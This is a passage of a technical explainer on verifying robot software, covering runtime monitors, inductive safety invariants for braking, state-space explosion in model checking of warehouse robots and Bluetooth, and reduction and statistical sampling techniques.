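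Looking up a fact is quick only after a program has derived it. In Yang and Holvoet's description of the vGOAL language, each reasoning cycle starts by combining a robot's beliefs with general background rules to find the smallest set of facts that satisfies them all. The interpreter, the program that runs vGOAL specifications, then performs similar derivations to find which constraints apply and which actions they allow. If no action is possible, it looks for messages the robot could send to get more information. It also processes incoming messages and updates the robot's beliefs and goals.

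The amount of computation these derivations need depends on the rules. A rule about two robots and two places has 3 × 3 × 9 × 9 = 729 possible combinations in the warehouse. With ten robots and thirty places, it has 90,000. A good implementation can skip many of them, but the work still grows with the fleet and the map.

Yang and Holvoet reported on more than 100 runs with the real robots, each lasting six to eight minutes. Sensor data arrived every half second, and the interpreter handled between 72,000 and 96,000 decisions in total. Most updates repeated the previous sensor data, and the interpreter processed these quickly. Execution time rose almost linearly with the number of active robots and also depended on the order of the rules in the specification. In the three runs for which they reported it, a decision on new sensor data took 0.2 to 0.8 seconds. The safety check added little to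 execution time, so most of this was probably spent on derivation.

The check also takes little computation because of work done earlier. Yang and Holvoet state that the interpreter generates safe decisions without further verification only if the specification is sound, meaning that it can achieve all goals and produces safe decisions in all realistic circumstances, including errors. They use model checking to establish this beforehand.

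### A safe state can have an unsafe future

Suppose a robot is driving at v = 2 m/s and can brake at a = 1 m/s². It needs two seconds to stop, during which it covers

v² / (2a) = 4 / 2 = 2 metres.

When an obstacle is 1.5 metres ahead of the robot, a check of the invariant "no collision" passes because no collision has occurred yet. But even if the robot brakes immediately, it will hit the obstacle one second later at 1 m/s.

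Checking one step ahead may not help. If the robot makes a decision every half second, the first step of full braking leaves it 0.625 metres from the obstacle, still moving at 1.5 m/s, and a check of that state also passes. The following step ends in the collision, and by then no safe action remains.

The three-valued monitor reports violations as early as the logic alone allows. The formula G ¬collision allows continuations in which the robot stops on the spot or the obstacle disappears, so the verdict stays inconclusive until the impact. A monitor could warn earlier by using a model of the robot's motion to predict what comes next, or by checking a stronger condition.

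Let d be the free distance to the obstacle. The robot can still stop in time if

v² / (2a) < d.

The robot in the example fails this test because 2 is greater than 1.5. Passing the test shows only that a safe future exists, since the robot could still ignore the obstacle and keep driving. For a lasting guarantee, every step the controller permits must also preserve the condition.

Full braking does preserve it. During a time t of braking, the robot travels vt − at²/2, and the free distance shrinks by that amount. The stopping distance shrinks by exactly the same amount, because

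(v − at)² / (2a) = v² / (2a) − (vt − at²/2).

The margin between the two distances therefore stays the same until the robot stops.

Driving on at constant speed uses up free distance without shortening the stopping distance. If the robot decides every T seconds, the controller may let it hold its speed for another step only if

vT + v² / (2a) < d.

At 2 m/s with T = 0.5 seconds, this requires more than 3 metres of free space. With 2.8 metres free, the robot must already brake, although it needs only 2 metres to stop. Accelerating requires even more space, calculated the same way.

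If the robot's free distance exceeds its stopping distance at the start, and every permitted step preserves this condition, then the condition holds after any number of steps and is called an inductive invariant. It also implies safety, because a stopping distance is never negative, so the free distance always stays above zero. "No collision so far" is an invariant the robot should satisfy, but it isn't inductive, because a permitted step can lead from a state where it holds to one where it fails.

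A monitor can check the condition in the current state with one short calculation, but it cannot show from observations that every permitted step preserves the condition. That requires algebra covering every speed and distance. Even if the condition has held for a thousand steps, the controller may fail to brake at the next one.

The guarantee also depends on the numbers in the formula. If a wet floor halves the braking power, the stopping distance doubles to 4 metres. If a person walks towards the robot at 1 m/s, the person covers 2 metres while the robot brakes, so the robot again needs 4 metres to stop before they meet. If the brake command had to wait 0.8 seconds for a decision, the robot would travel another 1.6 metres first. The calculation also assumes that the measured distance is correct, so sensor error needs a separate allowance.

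### Detection and enforcement

Runtime verification in the strict sense only detects violations. Leucker notes that the monitor typically does not change the program's execution when it observes one. Enforcement also blocks, changes or replaces an action, so it must be able to intervene in time and have a safe action to use instead.

To intervene in time, the monitor has to check an action before the robot carries it out. It can add the proposed action to the trace and test whether the result is a bad prefix. Yang and Holvoet point to two tools for ROS, ROSRV and ROSMonitoring, which intercept messages that violate safety requirements. This works for "never enter the blocked zone", where one forbidden move completes the violation, but not for "eventually deliver", because no single action makes delivery logically impossible. Blocking can even prevent delivery if it stops every move the robot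 tries to make.

A safe alternative to a rejected command may not exist. Refusing a command to move is usually enough to keep a stationary robot safe, but no command can prevent a collision when the robot is travelling at 2 m/s with 1.5 metres free. If the enforcement mechanism had ensured from the start that the robot always had room to stop, full braking would have remained a safe option. The proof that this stronger condition can be maintained therefore also supplies the safe alternative, which a fallback controller can carry out.

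An alarm doesn't identify the cause of a failure. If A1 misses a delivery deadline, it may have a damaged wheel or a wrong map, or A2 may be in its way. Leucker proposes a four-layer architecture called runtime reflection. The first layer records events, and the second runs the monitors. The third combines the monitors' verdicts to find a set of faulty components that would explain them, and the fourth reconfigures the system if possible. After a fatal error, the fourth layer may only be able to store the diagnosis for engineers to study later.

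Ahrendt and colleagues distinguish a monitor's passive reactions, which leave the execution unchanged or nearly so, from its active ones, which affect it. After an active reaction, the trace records the combined behavior of the robot and its monitor, so it no longer shows how the robot would have behaved on its own.

### What one trace cannot show

A trace without violations shows nothing about situations that did not occur. If A1 always collected its workpieces from P3, the trace contains no evidence about the route to P4. The trace also cannot determine whether the robots meet the CTL requirement that they can always still finish their deliveries, because it records only the path they took.

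In a finite model, a path that returns to the same state can repeat the same loop forever. Leucker and Schallhart warn against inferring this from a repeated pattern in an observed execution, because the observations usually cover only a few of the system's variables. For example, A1 may return to P3 with the same goal, but if the trace leaves out a slowly wearing brake, its next trip may end differently.

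The case for monitoring is stronger if the monitor is built into the final system. Leucker and Schallhart call this a form of "testing forever", which is complete in a certain sense because the monitor examines every execution that takes place. However, the monitor can find a fault only when it occurs, which may be too late to prevent harm.

A trace also doesn't contain probabilities. If the probability of a crash were 0.02 per attempt, as in the docking model above, a robot would still complete 50 attempts without a crash about 36% of the time. Showing with 95% confidence that the probability is below 0.02 would take about 150 attempts without a crash.

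Even that calculation needs a model, because it assumes that the attempts are independent and have the same crash probability. If the robot docked 150 times on a dry floor, the result is weak evidence about docking on a wet one. Leucker and Schallhart allow for monitors that return a probability as their verdict, but the trace supplies only the counts, and turning them into a probability for the next attempt requires added assumptions.

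## Why does the number of states explode, and what does that cost?

Unlike a monitor, a model checker has to cover every state of the model, and each added robot, variable or sensor multiplies the number of states. This exponential growth is called **state-space explosion**. It limits how many robots an engineer can include in a proof, and in how much detail.

### How the states multiply

A robot with 10 possible positions, 5 battery levels and 4 task modes (waiting, fetching, delivering and charging) has 10 × 5 × 4 = 200 states. A second robot can be in any of its own 200 states for each state of the first, so two robots have 200² = 40,000 combined states. Three have 200³ = 8 million, and four have 1.6 billion.

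These figures are upper limits, because the rules exclude some combinations. If no two robots may occupy the same position, three robots have 10 × 9 × 8 = 720 possible arrangements instead of 1,000, which leaves 5.76 million states, 28% fewer. But adding a fourth robot still multiplies that number by 140.

Extra detail has the same effect. If the model records 100 battery levels instead of 5, one robot has 4,000 states and three have 64 billion. The requirement can add states too. To check the three-step deadline from the previous section, the model checker has to track the age of the oldest open request, which multiplies the number of states by up to five.

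A model checker can cover many possible orders of events by exploring far fewer states. If three robots each take five independent steps, one robot moving at a time, the 15 steps can occur in 756,756 different orders. Each robot has completed between zero and five steps at any moment, so all these orders pass through only 6³ = 216 states. A model checker that recognises states it has already visited explores each one only once.

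Sensor inputs also multiply the number of cases to check. Ten independent yes/no inputs allow 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations at every step, and twenty allow 1,048,576. A robot with 200 states and ten such inputs has 204,800 pairs of state and input combination to check. If the model also stores the latest inputs, each pair can become a separate state.

Ferrando, Dennis and colleagues (2018) measured the number of states and the verification time for a car's cruise control program with four such inputs in *Recognising Assumption Violations in Autonomous Systems Verification*. The inputs were whether it is safe to accelerate, whether the car has reached the speed limit, whether the driver is braking and whether the driver is accelerating. When the model allowed all 16 combinations at every step, it had 949 states, and verifying one property took almost 19 minutes. Adding assumptions about the driver's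 behaviour cut this to 355 states and under 5 minutes.

### Efficient algorithms, enormous inputs

In theory, checking a PCTL formula is efficient. The time it takes grows in proportion to the length of the formula and is polynomial in the size of the model, which means that it stays below some fixed power of the number of states and transitions. A Markov chain gives the model checker about one linear equation to solve for each state. Textbook elimination takes about n³ operations for n equations, so twice as many states take eight times as long. Duflot, Kwiatkowska and colleagues explain in *A Formal Analysis of Bluetooth Device Discovery* that PRISM instead uses iterative methods, which suit large systems better.

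The number of states, n, grows exponentially with the size of the description. An engineer can describe a system with 8 million states by writing a few dozen lines for one robot and adding the others as copies. A description of four robots is therefore hardly longer than a description of three, but the fourth robot multiplies the number of states by 200. The check then takes 200 times as long if its time is proportional to the number of states, and 40,000 times as long if its time grows with the square of that number. Faster hardware helps little, because even in the proportional case a computer 200 times as fast could handle only one more robot.

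Memory often runs out before time does. Storing one 8-byte number per state takes 64 megabytes for three robots and 12.8 gigabytes for four, before counting the transitions. In an undated FAQ, PRISM's developers say the default settings should handle 10 million to 100 million states on a typical PC. Three of these robots would be within that limit, but four would exceed it by a factor of at least 16.

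### Seven hours for nine deliveries

The 2024 warehouse study by Yang and Holvoet shows the practical effect of this growth. They ran the analysis on a 2020 MacBook Air with an Apple M1 processor and 16 gigabytes of memory. Each of the three robots had a list of one to three deliveries. For each scenario, they generated a model and checked whether the safety invariants always hold and whether the robots can complete all deliveries without an error.

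The table shows seven of the ten published scenarios. The entry "P3, P4" stands for a delivery from P3 followed by one from P4, and all times are in seconds.

| A1 | A2 | A3 | States | Generating the NuSMV input | NuSMV checking | Storm checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P3 | P3 | P3 | 1,799 | 90 | 1.7 | 7.0 |
| P3 | P4 | P3 | 3,338 | 213 | 4.8 | 13 |
| P3, P3 | P3, P3 | P3, P3 | 8,484 | 1,067 | 28 | 62 |
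| P3, P3 | P4, P4 | P3, P3 | 16,139 | 3,321 | 95 | 182 |
| P3, P4 | P4, P3 | P3, P4 | 22,572 | 6,320 | 225 | 348 |
| P3, P3, P3 | P4, P4, P4 | P3, P3, P3 | 22,652 | 6,408 | 220 | 322 |
| P3, P4, P3 | P4, P3, P3 | P3, P4, P3 | 45,743 | 25,023 | 1,461 | 2,153 |

Generating the model took 98% of the total time in the smallest scenario and 94% in the largest. In the largest scenario, generation took almost seven hours, while checking the result with NuSMV took 24 minutes. Preparing the input for Storm took almost exactly as long as preparing it for NuSMV.

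To generate the model, a translator runs vGOAL's decision-making process on each new state to find what every robot could do next. It combines the robots' options into joint steps and repeats the procedure for the states they lead to. From the smallest scenario to the largest, the number of states grows by a factor of 25 and the generation time by a factor of 277, so the average time per state rises from 0.05 to 0.55 seconds. Yang and Holvoet attribute the long times to state-space explosion, but if the time per state had stayed constant, the generation time would have grown only by a factor of 25. The translator also has to generate the transitions and compare new states with those it has already found, which may explain the rest of the increase.

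The number of deliveries is a poor guide to the size of the model. Six deliveries from P3 alone produced 8,484 states, while six from a mix of stations produced 22,572. That is about as many as nine deliveries produced when each robot always used the same station. This is partly because a vGOAL state includes each robot's current goal, so a robot with two kinds of delivery has more possible states. Robots that use different pick-up stations can also occupy both at once, which allows more combinations of positions.

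Adding robots has a much larger effect. With the delivery lists from the last row, each robot on its own has a model of 125 or 142 states, which the translator generates in about four seconds. Multiplying the three robots' state counts gives about 2.5 million combinations. The joint model reaches fewer than 2% of them, because the robots have to reserve places before using them and all act in the same step of the model. Even so, adding two robots increased the time from seconds to seven hours. For cases like this, Yang and Holvoet also devised a quicker search for errors that checks smaller versions of the problem.

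NuSMV was about four times as fast as Storm in the smallest scenario and one and a half times as fast in the largest. The comparison is slightly uneven because the two versions of the second property are not quite equivalent. The PCTL version requires an error-free path to completion, while the CTL version, as printed, also accepts a path that passes through an error.

### Probabilities that depend on the list of options

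The Markov chain in this study has another weakness, which does not appear in the timings. The translator rescales the weights in each state, so the probability of each outcome depends on which other options the robot has.

For example, suppose A1 can drive to P3, which succeeds with probability 0.9 and fails with probability 0.1, or to P4, for which the specification states no probability. The weights are 0.9, 0.1 and 1, which sum to 2, so the chain contains a failed drive to P3 with probability 0.1/2 = 0.05. If the designer adds the option of waiting at P5, also without a stated probability, the sum becomes 3 and the probability of a failed drive to P3 falls to 0.033, although a drive there is still just as likely to fail.

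This problem does not affect the results in the table, because both properties depend only on which steps are possible. But an estimate of how likely a robot is to crash would partly reflect the number of options in the specification. A Markov decision process with the same states would avoid this.

### Billions of states in 268 kilobytes

The Bluetooth analysis mentioned earlier had a much larger state space, even though it covered only two devices. The sender broadcasts on a changing sequence of frequencies until it has heard enough replies, while the receiver listens on frequencies that change more slowly. Duflot and colleagues modelled every 312.5-microsecond tick of the devices' clocks.

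Most of the states arise because the clocks' starting values are unknown. The receiver can be at any of 4,096 ticks on any of 32 frequencies, which gives 131,072 settings. The sender's counters also allow 131,072 settings. Together the two devices have 131,072² = 17,179,869,184 possible initial states.

PRISM's developers at first found this model infeasible to check, and then split it into 32 Markov chains, one for each frequency on which the receiver might start. According to *Bluetooth Device Discovery*, a case study on PRISM's website, these chains had an average of 3.4 billion states when the sender waited for one reply and 56 billion when it waited for two. PRISM stored the average one-reply chain in 268 kilobytes. Storing a single 8-byte number for each of its states would have taken more than 27 gigabytes.

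The saving comes from **binary decision diagrams**, which describe many states at once. PRISM encodes each state as a row of bits. Each node of the diagram tests one bit and has one arrow for 0 and another for 1. Following the arrows leads to an answer, such as whether the state is reachable. In the extended version that PRISM uses for Markov chains, the answer can be the probability of a step. PRISM keeps only one copy of identical parts of the diagram and leaves out tests that don't affect the answer.

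Suppose two robots, A1 and A2, share a map of 1,024 squares, so ten bits describe each position. There are 1,048,576 pairs of positions, and 1,024 of them are collisions. A diagram that tests the first bit of both positions, then the second bit of both, and so on, needs only 32 nodes to represent all the collisions. A diagram that tests all ten bits of A1's position before any of A2's needs a separate branch for each of A1's 1,024 squares and grows to 3,071 nodes. Both diagrams represent the same set of states, so the order of the variables can affect a diagram's size as much as their number does.

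The Bluetooth protocol suits this method because it is repetitive. Its clocks advance the same way at every tick, and after a reply the receiver picks one of 128 equally likely delays. If engineers replaced these equal probabilities with 128 different measured ones, fewer parts of the diagram would be identical. The Bluetooth model also became less regular when it was extended to wait for a second reply. The number of states grew about 16 times, but the number of diagram nodes grew about 132 times, and the diagram reached 35 megabytes.

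The exhaustive analysis gave the expected waiting time for each of the 17 billion initial states. The longest was 2.57 seconds for one reply and 5.18 seconds for two.

The average one-reply chain has about 75,000 times as many states as the largest warehouse model. PRISM can build such a chain directly from a short description, using decision diagrams to handle whole sets of states together. NuSMV also uses decision diagrams, but they could not shorten the seven hours in the warehouse study because the translator generated the states one at a time before NuSMV started. A robot program full of special cases may also contain less repetition for the diagrams to compress.

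### What a single state costs

A small state space can take longer to check than a large one. Yang and Holvoet cite a comparison in which SPIN, a general-purpose model checker, verified a property of an agent program in 65 seconds, while Agent Java PathFinder (AJPF), a model checker built for agent programs, took 9 hours. The program controlled two robots that find and burn rubbish on a grid of 25 squares. Both times match the original figures, which also show that SPIN explored 333,413 states and AJPF only 23,655. AJPF therefore spent about 1.4 seconds on each state, roughly 7,000 times as long as SPIN.

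This was not a controlled comparison, because the SPIN result dates from 2006 at the latest and the AJPF result from 2012, and the two tools checked versions of the program written in different languages. Still, the difference is too large for a faster computer to explain. AJPF is slow because it executes the agent program's actual Java code along every possible path, as Dennis, Fisher and Webster explain in *Two-Stage Agent Program Verification*. In return, its results apply directly to the program that will run, and nobody has to build a separate model of it.

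Dennis and colleagues tested a compromise in which AJPF generates the model and SPIN checks it. They checked six increasingly complex properties of a program that coordinates four satellites, using a 2012 release of SPIN on a laptop with 8 gigabytes of memory. Generating the model took between 11 and 22 minutes, depending on how many facts AJPF had to record. SPIN then took between 4 and 24 seconds. The total time was about the same as with AJPF alone for the first five properties, but AJPF alone crashed on the sixth.

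The compromise saves time when several properties can be checked on one model. Checking the first five properties separately in AJPF took 80 minutes in total. Generating the most detailed model once and checking all six properties in SPIN would take about 23 minutes, based on the same figures. Likewise, for the warehouse, checking another property would add minutes to a seven-hour analysis, but changing the robots' rules would mean generating the model again.

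In 2018, AJPF took almost 19 minutes to check the cruise control experiment's 949 states, or about 1.2 seconds per state, so it was still slow six years after the rubbish-collection result. The vGOAL translator took only 0.05 to 0.55 seconds per state in 2024, but the comparison is rough because the programs and computers were different.

Checking a model that covers only the order of a program's steps may take negligible computation. *Agentproof* (2026) presents a tool that checks the workflows of software agents, represented as graphs of connected steps. One example, an email-sorting workflow, has 8 nodes and 7 connections. For a model this small, most of the effort goes into writing it. An equivalent SPIN model takes about 60 lines, and someone has to specify its states, transitions and properties by hand, whereas *Agentproof*'s tool extracts the graph automatically.

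The graph stays small because it leaves out the content of the emails. If the model also tracked ten yes/no facts about each message, such as whether it has an attachment or comes from a known sender, the 8 states could grow to 8 × 1,024 = 8,192. Without those facts, a model checker can confirm that a review step always comes before sending, but it cannot check a rule that applies only to messages with attachments.

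## How far can reduction and sampling postpone the choice?

Leaving the content of the emails out of a model makes it smaller, but it also rules out some questions. Some other techniques reduce the work and still give the exact answer, while others give up part of the answer in a controlled way. Both let an engineer postpone choosing between proving something about a simplified system and monitoring the real one. How long depends on the model's structure and the property.

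### Reductions that keep the answer exact

Decision diagrams change only how the computer stores the model, so every property keeps its exact value. They fail when the model contains too little repetition. *Tools at the Frontiers of Quantitative Verification* (Andriushchenko, Bork and colleagues, 2024) compares several tools on building the full state space of standard benchmark models. At least one tool succeeded on 204 of them. Storm's ordinary engine, which stores states individually, built 202. Its decision-diagram engine built 195, ran out of memory on four, and had an advantage only for some of the large models. The test probably understates the value of the diagrams, because the engine had to convert them into a list of individual states at the end.

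In the same comparison, an experimental engine using all 16 cores of a computer was on average 9.1 times as fast as its single-core version. That speedup is far smaller than the 200-fold increase in the number of states from adding one more of the 200-state robots.

**Symmetry reduction** treats two states as one if they differ only in which of several identical robots is doing what. Three robots with 200 states each have 8 million combined states, but only 1,353,400 if it doesn't matter which robot is which. Four robots have about 69 million instead of 1.6 billion. The reduction factor can't exceed the number of ways to reorder the robots, which is 6 for three and 24 for four. Adding the fourth robot therefore still multiplies the reduced number of states by about 51.

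Symmetry reduction gives an exact answer only if the rules and the property are the same for every robot. "A1 eventually delivers" refers to one robot, so the model checker may not swap A1 with the others. In Yang and Holvoet's warehouse, the robots are not interchangeable. When one robot collects from P4 and the other two from P3, the model has 2,976 states if that robot is A1, 3,338 if it is A2 and 3,660 if it is A3. The two pick-up stations may be interchangeable, since swapping P3 and P4 in all the delivery lists never changed the number of states.

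**Partial-order reduction** avoids exploring every order of independent steps, meaning steps that don't affect each other and lead to the same state in either order. In the earlier example with three robots taking five independent steps each, the possible orders pass through 216 states. If the property doesn't depend on the intermediate states, the model checker can follow a single order, which has only 16 states. The answer stays exact for deadlocks and for many LTL properties, but CTL and probabilistic properties need stricter conditions. The method cannot shrink the vGOAL models because their robots all act in the same step, so there are no alternative orders to remove.

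A model checker can also **merge equivalent states**. In a Markov chain, two states are equivalent if they have the same labels and the same probability of moving into each group of equivalent states. If the docking model records which of three identical chargers the robot is using, it has nine states (trying, docked and crashed for each charger). As long as the labels don't name the charger, these merge into the original three, and every PCTL formula over the labels keeps its value. But if one charger is worn and causes a crash with probability 0.021 instead of 0.02, its "trying" state must stay separate. The model checker usually has to generate the full model before it can find equivalent states, so merging would have saved little time in the warehouse study, where generation took more than 90% of the total.

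### Proving the parts separately

Compositional proof avoids building the joint model. The engineer proves that one component works if the others satisfy certain assumptions, and then proves that the others satisfy them. In the largest warehouse scenario, the separate models of the three robots have 409 states in total, while the joint model has 45,743.

For example, she might prove that each robot enters a place only after reserving it, and that the agent managing the reservations never gives one place to two robots at once. Together these results rule out two robots being in the same place. They don't rule out the blocked robots described earlier, because each of those robots can finish its deliveries when alone. To rule those out, she would also have to prove that every reserved place eventually becomes free, which depends on what the other robots do.

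Compositional methods depend on finding suitable promises, which is hard for complete software systems. In *Model Check What You Can, Runtime Verify the Rest*, Hinrichs, Sistla and Zuck judge these methods still impractical at that scale, despite much research.

### Abstraction with refinement

**Abstraction** merges states that are not equivalent. Suppose a robot's model has 10 positions, 4 task modes and 100 battery levels, which makes 4,000 states. With only two battery levels, "low" and "enough", it has 80, and three robots have 512,000 combined states instead of 64 billion. The smaller model must allow the battery to go from "enough" to "low" at any step, since it no longer records the exact level. It therefore contains every execution of the detailed model and some impossible ones, such as a full battery running low in one step.

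If no execution of the abstract model violates a safety property, no execution of the detailed model does either. A violation in the abstract model may be a false alarm, so the model checker tests whether the detailed model can follow the same path. If it can't, the checker splits "enough" into smaller ranges and tries again. In the worst case, this process, called **refinement**, continues until most of the detail has been restored. Abstraction can also wrongly confirm requirements such as "there is still some way to finish all deliveries", because the only way to finish in the abstract model may be impossible in the detailed one.

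An abstract model gives lower and upper bounds on a probability, and refining the model narrows the gap between them. *Symbolic Abstraction Refinement* (Bryce, Musliner and colleagues, 2026) uses this approach for probabilistic timed automata, which add clocks to the choices and probabilities of a Markov decision process. The controller decides when to act as well as what to do. Clock readings vary continuously, so the model checker groups them into regions.

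In one of their examples, an action leads to one location with probability 0.6 and to another with probability 0.4. The system can reach its target from the first location only if it acted immediately, and from the second only if it waited exactly one time unit. A model that doesn't distinguish these moments gives only the bounds 0 and 1 on the probability of reaching the target. Distinguishing the moments gives the true maximum, 0.6, because no single moment works for both locations.

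The established method separates the moments by splitting states and rebuilding the transitions that lead to them, which can force further splits all the way back to the initial state. SYMAR, developed by Bryce and colleagues, leaves states intact and attaches to each one a list of probability bounds for different parts of its clock region. It refines only along the most promising behaviours. Bryce and colleagues prove that the bounds contain the true probability at every stage, so a calculation that stops early still gives a valid range.

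In one benchmark, a protocol for choosing a leader in a network, SYMAR finished in 2.4 seconds with a search graph of 37 nodes. The established method took 235 seconds and built 86,380 states in 73 rounds of refinement. SYMAR's largest advantage was a factor of 108, on a security protocol with a deadline of 524 time units. With a deadline of 526, the established method needed no refinement and was slightly faster than SYMAR, so the factor of 108 is a poor guide to a typical case.

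SYMAR doesn't remove the state explosion either. It first computes a rough solution covering every region, and in the largest test, which had 818,139 regions, this step took 98% of the time. Bryce and colleagues don't guarantee that the bounds will always meet, although the bounds did meet to within the tolerance on every benchmark. All the benchmarks were communication and security protocols, so the results don't show how well the method works for robots.

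### Searching for errors first

**Bounded search** explores every execution up to a fixed number of steps. If the robots can block each other only after 12 steps, a search of 10 steps misses the fault. A search that finds no errors proves nothing about longer executions unless the engineer can show that every reachable state can be reached within the bound.

If the model includes probabilities, the search can also calculate the probability of the executions it has not explored. After three attempts, the docking robot has crashed with probability 0.0217 and is still trying with probability 0.0005. The probability that it eventually crashes is therefore between 0.0217 and 0.0222. The range would be much wider if most attempts ended in a retry.

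Yang and Holvoet's quick error search for vGOAL limits the number of deliveries instead of the number of steps. It first removes repeated deliveries from each robot's list and checks each robot alone. They prove that removing the repeats doesn't change the set of states for a single robot. The search then checks all the robots together with only one delivery each, for every combination of deliveries.

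For the largest warehouse scenario, this means three analyses of single robots and eight of all three robots with one delivery each. Yang and Holvoet report a total of 24,355 states for the eleven analyses, although their individual figures add up to 23,955. Generating and checking the models took about 1,500 seconds, compared with about 26,500 for the full case. The state count fell by only about half, but the time fell by a factor of almost 18 because the translator spends much less time per state on small models.

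Their theorem guarantees that any error the search finds refutes the specification, but not that the specification is correct if the search finds none. For example, the search can miss the robots blocking each other. If a robot with no deliveries left moves out of the way, this happens only when A1 has to return to P3 for a second delivery. The joint analyses don't include a second delivery, and the analysis of A1 alone doesn't include A2. The search is therefore useful while the rules are still changing, before the engineer spends seven hours on the full analysis.

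### Estimating from random runs

**Statistical model checking** estimates the probability that a property holds by simulating random runs of the model and calculating the share that satisfy it. It does this without building the state space and needs to store only the current state of a run, so memory use hardly depends on how many states the model has.

The number of runs depends on the precision the engineer wants. Let ε be the largest acceptable error and δ the acceptable probability that the estimate is off by more than that. By Hoeffding's inequality, the number of runs N is sufficient if

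N ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²).

An error of 0.01 with 95% confidence (ε = 0.01, δ = 0.05) requires 18,445 runs. The formula doesn't depend on the size of the state space, so the same number is enough for a thousand states or a trillion. Raising the confidence to 99% requires 26,492 runs. Reducing the error to 0.001 at 95% confidence requires a hundred times as many runs, about 1.84 million.

The formula overestimates the number of runs needed. *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards (extended version)* (Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues, 2024) recommends the Clopper-Pearson interval, which is calculated directly from the probabilities of each possible number of successes. For an error of 0.01, it gives the same guarantee with at most 9,701 runs.

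The time sampling takes also depends on how long each run lasts. Suppose a warehouse run contains 40 decisions, each taking 0.05 seconds, the average time per state for the smallest vGOAL model with three robots. Then 18,445 runs would take more than ten hours, longer than the exhaustive analysis of the largest scenario. Sampling saves time when simulation is fast or the state space is much larger than the warehouse's.

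The statistics can also be wrong. Budde and colleagues surveyed the default methods of existing tools and found that many do not provide the confidence they claim. Of the ten tools that estimate probabilities to within an error the user sets in advance, only two used a method with a proven guarantee. Estimates of averages, such as expected cost, are especially risky. In one test, the average was determined by a rare, very large value that 500 runs often missed, so a textbook 95% confidence interval contained the true average only about 39% of the time.

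Sampling is also harder for properties without a time limit, because if A1 hasn't delivered after 1,000 simulated steps, it might still do so later. To stop the run safely, the simulator must establish that A1 can no longer succeed, which in general can require storing as many states as an exhaustive search would. Kwiatkowska and colleagues therefore consider sampling particularly suitable for Markov chains and properties with a finite time horizon.

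### Rare failures

Suppose an engineer must show with 95% confidence that a robot's probability of failure per run is below one in a million. If the probability were exactly one in a million, N runs would all succeed with probability (1 − 0.000001)^N, which falls to 5% at about 3 million runs. She therefore needs about 3 million runs without a failure, or about 4.7 million in total if one fails. Using Hoeffding's formula to estimate the probability to within one in a million would require 1.8 trillion runs.

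At 1,000 runs per second, 3 million runs take 50 minutes. A limit of one in a billion requires 3 billion runs, which take about 35 days. An exhaustive model checker solves the same number of equations whether a failure is common or rare, though it must solve them more precisely when the probability is tiny.

Rare-event simulation can reduce the number of runs. Importance sampling makes failures more likely in the simulated model and then corrects the estimate. Importance splitting copies the runs that come closest to a failure. Suppose a run must pass six stages to reach a failure, and passes each with probability 0.1. The simulator starts 1,000 runs, and about 100 pass the first stage. It copies these to get back to 1,000 runs and continues to the next stage. Multiplying the six pass rates gives an estimate near one in a million from 6,000 partial runs.

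The simulator needs a way to identify states that are close to a failure. According to *A Taxonomy of Distance Metrics for Time-Sensitive Importance Splitting* (2026), the efficiency of splitting depends strongly on where the levels are. *Time-Sensitive Importance Splitting* (2025) says that earlier automatic methods for choosing levels are ineffective when the failure depends on unlikely timing, and proposes one that takes the clocks into account.

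A specialised method may also be wrong by more than its stated margin of error. In Andriushchenko and colleagues' comparison, one event had a probability of 9 in 100 million. DFTRES, a tool designed for fault trees, estimated 1.3 in 100 million even with the longest time limit, and its interval did not contain the true value. Two other tools, FIG and MODES, both estimated 9.1 in 100 million. The engineer normally uses sampling because the exact calculation is too large, so she may have no exact value to check an estimate against.

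### Choices that the model leaves open

A simulator cannot run a Markov decision process until something resolves its choices. *Lightweight Monte Carlo Verification of Markov Decision Processes with Rewards* (2014) notes that how they are resolved may radically affect the system's behaviour. Choosing at random is easy, but it gives the result for one random policy and hides the gap between the best and worst policies, as in the earlier example with the safe and risky procedures.

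The simulator can also try many policies. *Scalable Verification of Markov Decision Processes* (2013) represents each policy by the seed of a random number generator, so the computer doesn't have to store the action for every state. But *Smart Sampling for Lightweight Verification of Markov Decision Processes* (2014) points out that the computation needed to find a nearly optimal policy depends on what share of all policies is nearly optimal.

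The share of policies that cause a failure can be tiny. If a robot makes ten decisions with two options each, and only one of the 1,024 possible policies causes a collision, the simulator must try 3,067 random policies for a 95% chance of including that one. With twenty decisions and still only one such policy, it must try about 3 million.

Testing many policies also requires stricter statistics. If each of 3,067 estimates is wrong with probability 5%, about 150 of them will be wrong, and the worst-looking policy may be one of those. One remedy is to divide δ by 3,067, but Hoeffding's formula then requires about 59,000 runs for each policy, or 180 million in total. Even then, a policy that the simulator didn't try may have a higher crash probability than the highest one found. Bryce and colleagues likewise say that sampling is suited to finding a counterexample, but not to proving that no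 policy violates the property.

### A dropped block

*AS2FM* (Henkel, Lampacrescia and colleagues, 2025) applied statistical model checking to robots that run on ROS 2, the current generation of ROS. Many of these robots follow a behaviour tree, a diagram that determines which skill the robot uses next. AS2FM translates the tree, along with models of the other software and the environment, into a form that model checkers can read.

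The test case was an assembly robot that may drop a block while moving it. The model consisted of 14 state machines. The requirement was that the robot either completes the move or, if the move is aborted, starts its recovery procedure in time. The estimated probability of meeting this requirement was 0.499, with a maximum error of 0.01 at 95% confidence.

The cause, visible in the recorded runs, was that the tree checked for a fallen block only before the move began, and in the model the block fell during half of the moves. Henkel and colleagues replaced one node of the tree with a version that repeats the check during the move, and the estimate rose to 1. Verification took less than a second on an ordinary computer.

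This fault was easy to find by sampling, because ten runs would reveal it with 99.9% probability. The second result is weaker than a proof, because with an error of 0.01, a fault that occurs in one run in 200 could remain. Henkel and colleagues acknowledge that sampling can miss rare cases. The statistical method in their simulator performs well in tests, but Budde and colleagues note that it has no proven guarantee for probabilities near one half, such as 0.499. AS2FM produces a network of Markov decision processes, so an estimate may also depend on how the simulator resolves any open choices.

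Henkel and colleagues also compared their AS2FM tools, which provide an estimate, with BehaVerify, which checks behaviour trees exhaustively and provides a proof. A simulated robot had to reach randomly placed goals on a square grid. AS2FM was slower on grids up to 110 squares wide, partly because it models communication in more detail, and faster on larger ones. Its running time grew linearly with the grid size, while BehaVerify's grew exponentially. The comparison covers only this example, because they left out the other scaling example from the BehaVerify paper, which they believed was designed to suit that tool's optimisation.

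### When exhaustive checking must yield

| Remedy | What it gives up | When it stops helping |
|---|---|---|
| Decision diagrams | Nothing in the answer | The model has little repetition |
| Symmetry reduction | Properties that single out one robot | Robots have different rules or priorities |
| Partial-order reduction | Properties that depend on the order of independent steps | Robots interact often or move in the same step |
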